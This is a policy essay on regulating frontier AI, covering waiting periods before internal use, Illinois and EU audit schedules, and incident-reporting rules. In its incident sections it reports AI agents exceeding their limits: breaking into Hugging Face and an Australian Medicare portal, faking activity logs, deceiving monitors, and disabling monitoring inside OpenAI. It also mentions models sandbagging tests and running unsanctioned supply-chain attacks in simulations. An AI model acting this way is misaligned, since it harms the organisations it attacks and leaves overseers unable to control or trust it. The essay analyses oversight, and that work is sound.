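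Anthropic is voluntarily trying a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen the period later, and links the difference between 14 and 60 days to investor pressure to keep up with competitors.

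A waiting period gives evaluators time to test a model but does not itself require testing. The separate duty to assess risk would require the company to use that time. A 14-day wait is half the EU Code's 20 business days (four weeks), while a 60-day wait would roughly match the two months that GPT-4's testers reportedly needed.

Forecasters expect these waits to slow AI development only modestly. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay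 superintelligence by 37 days. The two sets of figures are not independent, and Lifland stresses how uncertain his are.

The delays are short because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. This disappoints people who want a real slowdown. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day offer inadequate and thinks companies should stop altogether. But the wait is also easier to defend as a testing period, since it would disrupt a developer's work less than a complete halt to research.

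### What would start the clock?

Anthropic's 14 days run from the end of training, which is not a clearly defined point. Developers save many copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and often keep adjusting the model after the main run. A company could use a nearly finished checkpoint for research before the 14 days began. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists possible starting points: the first checkpoint, the final one, or any checkpoint similar enough to the version the company eventually uses.

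Under the post's preferred option, the waiting period would begin when the developer sent an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights. The developer could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed, perhaps 10 at first and later up to 90. The rule would cover a family of models as soon as any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint from the wait early to deal with a specific incident, such as a model already causing damage.

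SB 27, a Californian bill introduced in December 2026, would instead start a waiting period at the last change to a model's weights, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors. During the waiting period, a developer could train and evaluate the model, sell access to it, and use it for safety and security work, but could not use it to automate frontier AI research. The bill would apply from April 2027 to developers that had spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and had trained a model using more than 10^25 operations. Because the bill sets a threshold for spending rather than revenue, it could cover a laboratory with no customers.

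Counting the waiting period from a model's last change handles gradual updates well. A company that retrained a model every night could never use it for research, because each retraining would restart the wait. It would have to freeze a version and wait, which would also give evaluators a stable model to test. However, giving the frozen model better tools would not restart the waiting period.

Verifying compliance is harder than choosing the date. A hash can show that particular weights existed when the developer filed it, and an auditor with access to the company's systems could check whether the model now running is the same one. But the hash cannot show that nobody used the model beforehand, or that the company has no better model it never filed. To check those things, an auditor would need records of what ran on the company's computers and some assurance that the records were complete.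 Amodei proposes evaluators with "employee-like access", who might be able to get both. Without such access, as Kwon and Casper argue, insiders may be the only reliable source of information about violations.

### Objections from developers

Companies have good reason to worry about trade secrets. An unreleased model may be a developer's most valuable asset, and a regulator's files could leak through a security breach or a public-records request. Kwon and Casper reply that banking, nuclear and pharmaceutical regulators already handle confidential material, and that nuclear inspectors work on site. The FRONTIER Act would exempt IVO reports held by the government from public-records requests, and a filed hash would reveal nothing useful about the weights. These protections reduce the risk of a leak but don't eliminate it.

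Developers can also object that internal use has no clear beginning. A model may move from an experiment to daily work over several weeks without a formal decision to deploy it. This objection is strong against a vague word such as "extensively", but weaker against a rule based on a filing, a permission or a change to the weights. Those events are somewhat arbitrary, as is a launch date, but a company can tell when they have happened.

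The hardest objection to answer is the burden on ordinary research. Researchers try many models that don't work out, and formally assessing each one would take time that safety staff could spend on the dangerous ones. Amodei's wait would therefore apply only to models significantly more capable than earlier ones, and SB 27 would exempt safety and security work. That exemption could become a loophole, because a better method for finding a model's mistakes may help researchers make it both safer and more capable.

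Kwon and Casper argue that oversight of internal use need not create much new work, because developers already take similar safety measures for the products they sell. This is convincing for tests, which a developer can run once for both internal use and products, but less so for safeguards such as refusals, which researchers often remove to study what the model can do.

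## What do audits on fixed dates catch, and what do they miss?

An audit on a fixed date is due whether or not a developer has released anything, so it can cover internal practices that a duty triggered by release does not. Illinois is the only American state that requires frontier developers to have such audits. Its audits should be good at showing whether a company follows its own safety rules. They will be slow to cover new models, because on an annual schedule the average wait between a release and the next audit is about six months.

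### The Illinois audit, step by step

The yearly audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, and a company that first qualifies later has 90 days before the duty applies. If a developer's revenue first passes $500 million in 2028, the developer becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029, because the revenue test uses the preceding calendar year. The audit duty then applies to it from 1 April 2029.

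The company chooses and pays the auditor. Under the Act as the Illinois General Assembly passed it, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must also have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety. An accounting firm could presumably qualify if it had hired such specialists before.

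The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and may limit copying and note-taking. These restrictions protect trade secrets but make it harder to check the auditor's work afterwards.

The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has "substantially complied". The report must describe and explain any material deviations, recommend improvements, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. It also lists the people who took part, their conflicts of interest, the methods they used and the kind of information they reviewed, and the lead auditor signs it.

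Once the report arrives, the developer has 30 days to make a summary and a redacted version public and to send the redacted version to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. But the Act exempts unredacted copies that officials hold from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain one sometimes.

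The timetable is looser than "annual audit" suggests. The Act requires a developer to "annually retain" an auditor but sets no deadline for finishing the audit, and the 30 days start only when the report arrives. A company could apparently hire its first auditor in December 2028 and publish nothing until well into 2029. If "annually" means once per calendar year, it could also hire one auditor in January 2028 and the next in December 2029, almost two years later. The Act tells auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which may rule out the longest delays and gaps.

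Under the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed version of the bill, a developer that has no audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A bad audit carries no penalty in itself, but a developer that breaks its own framework risks the same fines, and the audit report may be the best evidence that it did. The law firm Cooley (2026) warns clients that these reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and advises them to consider in advance which documents legal privilege protects.

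### Following the rules and being safe

The auditor checks compliance with only one section of the Act, which covers the frontier AI framework and its yearly review, the transparency reports at release, the quarterly summaries on internal use, and the ban on misleading statements. The audit does not cover the duties to report incidents to the state and to protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections. The statutory text limits the audit to "this Section", although Cooley describes it as covering the whole Act.

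A company's framework might treat a model as acceptable if it solves fewer than 60% of a set of hacking exercises. If a new model solves 55%, the staff record the score, and the company releases the model, the auditor would find that the company had complied. The auditor does not have to ask whether 60% was a sensible limit, whether the exercises resembled real networks or whether the model was deliberately underperforming. The recommendations the Act calls for also concern compliance, so the audit report need not propose a better test.

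The ban on misleading statements brings the auditor closest to the model. If a transparency report claims that a model gave no useful help with nerve agents, the auditor can hardly judge that claim without seeing the test records. An auditor who discovered that testers had thrown out the worst runs might well have found a violation, although the Act excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. This check could be quite valuable even if the auditor runs no new tests.

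### Six-monthly updates under the EU Code

The EU's *Code of Practice* has a shorter interval and focuses more on the model. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a signatory to send the AI Office an updated model report at least every six months if the model is among the signatory's most capable on the market. The update must be based on a full risk assessment, in which the developer identifies the risks, analyses each one (partly by testing the model) and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the developer adds safeguards and reassesses.

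The developer does not have to repeat any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. A six-monthly update also does not necessarily involve a new outside evaluation. The report must include available reports from outside evaluators or justify their absence, but a developer could presumably rely on an earlier outside evaluation if its results still held.

The text of the Code on artificialintelligenceact.eu also gives three situations in which no six-monthly update is due:

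- the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report;
- the developer will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month;
- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an already assessed one for every risk identified.

A company that replaces its best model every two months will therefore seldom owe a six-monthly update. The interval matters mainly for a flagship model that the company keeps selling and improving for a long time. A new model's own report is due when the model enters the market. Signatories must also update a report early if they have reasonable grounds to think their safety justification no longer holds, for instance after a near miss or a big improvement in testing methods.

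Signatories must also assess their own safety frameworks at least every 12 months, which is the nearest European equivalent of the Illinois audit. The European assessment covers whether the company followed its framework and whether the framework is adequate for current models and those expected over the next year, but the company may do the assessment itself. Illinois requires an outside auditor, but the auditor only has to check whether the company followed the rules.

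### How long a new model waits

If audits take place every T days and a release is equally likely on any day of the cycle, the wait from a release to the next audit averages T/2 days and can be as long as T days. The table applies this to three audit intervals and a developer that releases a model every 60 days.

| Interval between audits | Average wait | Longest wait | Models released per interval |
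|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46 days | 91 days | 1 or 2 |
| 6 months | 91 days | 183 days | 3 |
| 12 months | 183 days | 365 days | 6 |

If the developer's six models came out 30, 90, 150, 210, 270 and 330 days after an annual audit, the next audit would come 335 days after the first release but only 35 days after the last. By then, five of the six models would already have successors. An auditor could still check the records of all six releases, which is enough for a compliance audit. But a warning about the first model would come too late for most of the people who had used it.

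The public would wait even longer. If the audit took 90 days and the developer used all of its 30 days before publishing, people would read about a typical model some 300 days after its release. A developer that knew when its audit would begin could also time a model's release for a week later, leaving 358 days until the next audit began.

The assumption of one model every 60 days is close to OpenAI's pace in 2026, judging by British government tests. The UK's AI Security Institute published results for GPT-5.5 on 30 April, as Digital Today reported, and for GPT-6 Astra on 28 September. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which the institute published on 1 December, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That makes four OpenAI models in 215 days, or one about every 72 days, though launch dates would give a somewhat different figure. If audits took place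 every 1 January, the next one would have come 246 days after the GPT-5.5 report, 95 days after the GPT-6 Astra report and 31 days after the GPT-6.2 Astra report.

### What can change between two audits

The institute's results also show how far AI capabilities can advance within one annual cycle. The institute tests hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small company network with weak defences.

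The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at it, but by 1 December GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in every completed run. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

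Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main ways the test made things easier for the models: the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Because of these advantages, the result doesn't show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a real company, but it does show a large jump in ability since April. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing.

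If officials had tested models only once a year, in March 2026, they would have found that no model could complete even the small, weakly defended network. That would still have been their latest finding in December.

The institute also tracks, over a longer period, how long a cybersecurity task models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert needs. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, compared with its estimate of every 8 months the previous November, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the faster rate, the length grows about 2.4-fold in six months and nearly sixfold in a year, so models that could reliably manage a one-hour task at one annual audit could manage a task of almost six hours by the next. Newer models have already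 exceeded the projections.

New models can differ from earlier ones in behaviour as well as ability. In September the AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) more often than earlier OpenAI models. A company whose annual audit had covered only the earlier models would have had no reason to mention this increase.

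### What fixed dates do well

A company cannot delay a fixed-date audit by using the tactics that delay a release duty or by keeping a model for internal use. The audit also includes models that went on sale before the law's release duties began, as long as the company's framework covers them.

Audits on fixed dates also suit company-wide practices. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which auditors examine the most visible or best-behaved system and miss a riskier one elsewhere. A developer may have internal research models, previews for partners, versions fine-tuned for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. It may also protect its stored model weights badly even if its public service is secure. A review of one launch could easily miss all of this. An annual auditor can ask about it, and the Illinois framework has to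 cover internal use and the security of unreleased weights.

An annual auditor also sees several decisions together. If a company gave its testers six weeks with one model, four with the next and two with the one after that, each release might look acceptable by itself, but the trend would be much more obvious in a year's records.

Fixed dates also help auditors and companies plan. An auditor who knows the date can hire specialists and reserve their time, which is difficult if a developer announces a launch with two weeks' notice. Cooley advises developers to start preparing well before the first Illinois audit, because the necessary governance structures can take a long time to build. It also advises them to keep consistent records of evaluations, risk assessments and incidents.

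A company can also use the notice to rush through overdue reviews in the month before the auditors arrive, so it might look more careful than it had been all year. Dated records make this harder, and auditors can ask for a sample from any month. Surprise visits would be more effective, and the most demanding audits that Brundage and colleagues propose include unannounced inspections.

### How deep, and how often?

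Brundage and colleagues argue that no single interval suits everything an auditor might examine. They recommend a deep review once or twice a year for what changes slowly, such as safety culture, security and the procedures for approving a release. Training runs, releases and incidents would each trigger a separate review. Automated monitoring would run continuously for what changes fastest, including the filters around a model and the tools it can use.

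They also want audit conclusions to expire. Each certificate would name the model version, safeguards and deployment method it depends on. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level until auditors had looked again. They think some audit findings can become misleading "within days or weeks". They acknowledge that experts have not agreed on which changes are material.

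The paper also proposes four levels of assurance, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Its cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Estimated cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice |
| 2: moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs |
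| 3: high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The third and fourth were not yet feasible when they wrote in January 2026.

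The Illinois audit does not fit neatly into this scheme. Its access to internal documents resembles the second level, at which auditors also interview staff and review how the company actually made its decisions. But Illinois does not require auditors to rerun a sample of the company's tests, attack the model themselves or look for signs that it was deliberately underperforming, as second-level auditors would.

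Thorough audits are also harder to repeat often. If a second-level audit took four months, a half-yearly schedule would keep auditors at the company for two thirds of the year. It might then be simpler for them to stay, as the embedded evaluators in Amodei's proposal would. The FRONTIER Act goes partway, with six-monthly reports from an assessor who has continuing access.

A law can also tie audits to events instead of dates. Cooley notes that Vietnam's AI law requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and again after significant changes. This avoids the average six-month wait for a new model's audit, but it brings back the disputes about what counts as deployment or a significant change.

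### How annual audits became law

California came close to requiring annual audits first. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of very large models hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 to check their compliance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His main objections were that it selected models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security about smaller models. The veto is therefore weak evidence of whether audits themselves were acceptable.

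Legislators removed third-party audit requirements from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act before those bills became law. Illinois kept its audit requirement in SB 315. The state Senate passed the bill on 21 May 2026 after four floor amendments, and the General Assembly adopted it on 29 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. The software company Airia gives the votes as 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), written for clients of the law firm Skadden.

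Pritzker said Congress should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, and he blamed "special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation", according to the Daily Herald. Levi and colleagues stress that state action has left companies with a patchwork of laws. Illinois partly addresses this by letting a developer comply with a federal law instead, if state officials have designated that law as equivalent and it requires audits at least as strict.

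The votes may have been lopsided partly because the duty is mild. Developers had almost 18 months to prepare, they choose their own auditors, and no auditor can stop a release. Virginia is also approaching the idea cautiously. DLA Piper reports that a new law there directs officials to study whether independent verification organizations would be feasible in the state.

### Cost and the supply of auditors

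Cost is a fairly weak objection to audits for companies of this size. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of the revenue of a developer just over the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share from the biggest companies. The larger burden may be on safety staff, who would have to find records and answer questions while also testing the next model. The maximum fine for a first failure to have an audit is about the same as the estimated price of a second-level audit, so a company that cared only about money might be tempted to skip it once. That would be a poor long-term plan, because of the bad publicity and the $3 million maximum fine for later violations.

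The supply of auditors is a more serious problem. Brundage and colleagues say there are few technical experts, and many of them hold shares in the companies they would audit. They suggest barring lead auditors from directly holding these shares, and letting other specialists take part if they disclose their holdings. Stricter rules would make audits more independent but might leave too few people to do them.

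Having few clients creates a second conflict of interest. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into doubt once one client provides more than about 10% or 15% of its fees. A specialist firm with four equal clients would get 25% of its income from each, and would need seven equal clients to get below 15%. There are few frontier developers, so the firm would probably have to find other work, such as auditing smaller AI companies.

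The Illinois ban on fees that depend on the audit's result deals with only part of this problem. An auditor who expects a developer to hire it again next year has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee is guaranteed. Annual audits make the problem worse in one respect, because the developer will need an auditor every year. Brundage and colleagues want the industry to move towards payment that does not come directly from the audited company, and asked for progress by the end of 2026.

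### Dates that come only once

Unlike a recurring audit, a starting date brings a duty into force only once. In Illinois, the duties start in two stages, with the framework and audit requirements taking effect a year after the others, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The audit largely excludes conduct before the starting date. Suppose a company tests a model carelessly in November 2027, releases it in December and keeps selling it throughout 2028. Illinois would not yet have required the company to have a framework during the testing, so the auditor could not report the careless tests as a breach of that duty. California's framework duty would already have applied, but California has no auditor to check compliance. From January 2028, the Illinois framework must also cover the company's existing frontier models, so the auditor could check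 how the company managed the model's risks from then on.

The first audit may reveal little because the framework and audit duties start on the same day. An auditor who began work in January 2028 would have only a few weeks of compliance to examine. An audit at the end of the year would be more informative, but the company would have gone longer without one.

Legislators can cover older models by setting a separate deadline for them. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gave developers of general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. Such a deadline brings each old model under the rules once, so a recurring duty is still needed to keep the assessment up to date.

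## What must be reported after an incident, and does a report lead to an evaluation?

An incident trigger can alert officials to a problem within days, while an annual audit might not find it for months. But most of these laws require only a report, and nobody has to test the model again. The definition of a reportable incident can also be very narrow. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and California officials said the break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report.

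### What counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the enacted text of SB 53, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
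- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category can apply before any harm occurs. Legislators added this restriction late. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists an amendment to the bill that limited certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

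The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. Congress, has the same four categories but drops the requirement of injury for stolen weights and loss of control. The bill does not define "loss of control", so the term could cover anything from an agent that deletes the wrong folder to one that copies itself to another company's servers.

The EU's Code of Practice covers more ordinary harms, such as the death of one person, and sets a different deadline for each.

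| Instrument | First report due | If life is at imminent risk | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | New York's Department of Financial Services |
| SB 315 | 72 hours | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Illinois' emergency management agency and Attorney General |
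| Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | No separate deadline | European AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 72 hours | 24 hours, to law enforcement | Commerce Department |

The Code allows more time to report a death than to report a power cut, presumably because others can still limit the damage while a disruption spreads.

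The 24-hour rule in SB 53 is weaker than it looks because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four categories of incident require harm that has already happened. On a literal reading, a developer that learned that thieves had its weights and planned to use them in an attack would have no reporting deadline, even though the danger to life was imminent.

### When the clock starts

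SB 53 gives a company 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, but does not define "discovering". A company could argue that it discovers an incident only when its investigators have confirmed each part of the definition of an incident. The FRONTIER Act and New York's law start their reporting periods earlier, when there is a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

Suppose engineers find on 1 March that a model has been sending its supervisors false logs, and an internal review concludes on 20 March that this materially increased catastrophic risk. The report could be due on 4 March under a reasonable-belief test, while under SB 53 the company could argue that it isn't due until 4 April.

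The FRONTIER Act uses a different test to start the reporting deadline for urgent incidents. The developer has 24 hours to report from when it "discovers" an incident that poses an imminent risk to life. Read literally, this wording could give a developer with good grounds for suspicion but no confirmation longer to report a life-threatening incident than a less serious one, which the drafters probably did not intend.

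None of this wording settles whose knowledge starts the reporting period. An engineer may see the warning signs weeks before a manager understands them. Under the Code, the period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, so obvious damage does not start it while the cause is still unclear.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents but sets fines only for large ones. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation against any frontier developer. Each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation, so a report ten days late could lead to fines of up to $10 million.

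### What follows a report

Under SB 53, a developer's initial report need only give the date, a plain description of the event, the reasons it qualifies as an incident and whether it involved internal use of a model. California's Office of Emergency Services must review each report and may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The law does not require anyone to test the model.

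A new test could still become compulsory through a large developer's own binding framework, which must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If the company promises in the framework to repeat the relevant safety tests after an incident, skipping them is a violation. A company can avoid this obligation by promising only to "investigate".

The EU Code goes further by requiring developers to send interim and final reports. METR explains that interim reports are due at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and the final report is due within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must describe the chain of events, the root cause and any corrective measures. For an incident resolved on 1 June, the final report would be due by 31 July.

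A root-cause analysis explains one event. It may show that a badly configured server let an agent escape, but not whether the model would try to escape from a well-configured one. METR wants investigations to cover that too. According to The Decoder, it has urged companies to log incidents systematically and, for the most serious, to find out what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training produced them. It would prefer independent researchers to do this work or at least review it.

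An incident can also lead to a new evaluation through the Code's rule on updating model reports early, but the developer decides whether its safety justification has failed. The FRONTIER Act would take that decision away from the developer by letting an official order an assessment after an incident.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report gives the main dates. The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July, while OpenAI was measuring their hacking ability. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July. It linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day, told the company, and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

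Hugging Face was the first to detect the intruder. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by an autonomous AI agent system that staff had discovered earlier that week. The company reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts.

OpenAI also had earlier warnings. On 27 June, a security alert led its staff to agents that were using an internal service to exchange messages and move around the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of that service. The responders took it offline, and testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

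The deadlines depend heavily on which of these dates counts as the discovery, if the event was reportable at all.

| Possible start | What OpenAI's staff knew | 72 hours ends | 15 days ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents were misusing an internal service | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of that service | 8 July | 20 July |
| 19 July | There was suspicious activity on OpenAI's network | 22 July | 3 August |
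| 20 July | The activity was probably linked to Hugging Face | 23 July | 4 August |

If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of 5 July, its report would have been due three days before the agents compromised Hugging Face. Officials might not have acted in time, but someone outside OpenAI would have known. Under a 15-day deadline counted from 20 July, OpenAI could have waited until August to report.

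**California's** SB 53 was in force. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". This is clearly right for three of the law's four incident categories, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion.

The deception category is more arguable. Mission Local cites METR's finding that agents faked parts of their activity logs. SB 53 excludes only behaviour that an evaluation was *designed to elicit*, though Mission Local's summary suggests that it excludes all incidents within an evaluation. OpenAI had designed this evaluation to measure hacking, not lying to supervisors. The deception must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk". An official could reasonably find that it did, given that the agents had escaped their developer's control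 and attacked another company.

**New York and Illinois.** Neither state's law was in effect. METR describes both as very similar to California's, apart from a few points such as their faster deadlines, so the same argument about deception would probably arise.

If the proposed FRONTIER Act had been in force, its loss-of-control category would almost certainly have applied by 20 July, and a report would have been due by 23 July. The category arguably would have applied as early as 5 July, when OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken over an internal service.

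**The EU.** OpenAI has signed the Code, which gives five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Counting from 20 July, the report would have been due on 25 July. The Code may not have applied, because an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the hacking. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI (2026) described only the research model as "pre-release". In any case, the AI Office could not enforce the rules until 2 August.

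OpenAI's announcement on 21 July came before most of these deadlines. The blog post would not by itself satisfy a duty to file with an agency, but the public learned more from it than it would have from a confidential filing.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

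If OpenAI had known about the breach by 30 June, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 3 July and California's 15-day deadline on 15 July. If it had found the breach only on 20 August, while reviewing old activity, the deadlines would have been 23 August and 4 September.

SB 53 probably did not require a report at either time. Because the effects were minor, the categories that depend on injury or catastrophic harm do not apply, which leaves deception of the developer. The New York and Illinois laws probably would not have required a report either. The FRONTIER Act would have required one if an agent entering a government system without permission counts as a loss of control, as it does in ordinary language. In Europe, the most plausible category would be a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days.

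None of these reports would have gone to Australia. The three states, the Commerce Department and the AI Office would each receive their own, and SB 53 does not list foreign governments among the bodies to which California may forward a report. The 24-hour rule is more flexible about who must be told, but it applies only when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A country whose systems an American model has broken into therefore depends on the developer's goodwill, the country's own laws or an informal call from another government to learn of the incident.

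### What the European definition covers

The AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report "serious incidents". It defines these as incidents or malfunctions of an AI *system* that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Lawyers can dispute at least three parts of this.

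The first is the word "system", because a model becomes part of a system when someone builds it into a product or connects it to tools. A developer could argue that an incident in a customer's product involves the customer's system rather than its own. But the duty to report would mean little if developers could ignore what their models do in products.

The meaning of "indirectly" is also uncertain. If a nurse gives a wrong dose after reading a chatbot's summary of a patient's notes, the model may have contributed to the harm, but so did the nurse and the hospital checks that failed to catch the error. A broad reading would cover many ordinary medical errors, while a narrow one might exclude most harm from models that only give advice.

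Cybersecurity is the most important gap for the 2026 cases. The Act's list of serious incidents does not mention security breaches, but the Code covers them, expressly including the theft of model weights. A developer might argue that a voluntary code cannot add to the statute, so a break-in that destroyed nothing is not a serious incident. The AI Office could reply that signatories accepted the Code's deadlines when they signed, but that would not work against Meta, which did not sign.

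On any of these readings, the incident must have led to harm or a breach. If a firewall stopped an agent at the last moment, the incident would not qualify.

### What OpenAI disclosed, and the lawsuit

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from voluntary disclosure. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Mission Local reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their agents gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and that SB 53 did not cover those either.

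OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face case. No law required this investigation, which was the closest thing to an independent evaluation after the incident. OpenAI limited it to activity from 26 June to 13 July, a span of 18 days, although the company had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. A regulator would need that information to decide when OpenAI "discovered" the problem. The reports came out on 26 August, and the headline of Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, referred to "what OpenAI still hasn't disclosed".

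California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He accuses the company of misleading the public and of creating a public nuisance by developing advanced models without necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

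The complaint alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", which is close to the wording of SB 53's deception category. This appears to conflict with the emergency office's view that the hack was not reportable, but the two positions may be compatible because the lawsuit covers much more than one incident. The complaint also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The evaluation exclusion would not apply to those agents, because they were doing ordinary work rather than taking a test.

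The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta called the hack one of "80 known incidents". That is four times the number on OpenAI's October list. The two counts may use different definitions of an incident, which is one reason to want a common definition.

No official count of reports under SB 53 exists to compare with either number. The emergency office's first annual report is not due until January 2027, and it will contain only anonymous, combined information. The individual reports are exempt from public-records requests. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

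### What incident reporting misses

Incident reporting rules apply only after something has happened. If a model could help someone make a pathogen but nobody has yet tried, there is nothing to report, and the first report might follow an outbreak. Incident reporting is therefore a poor substitute for testing when the first failure could be the worst one.

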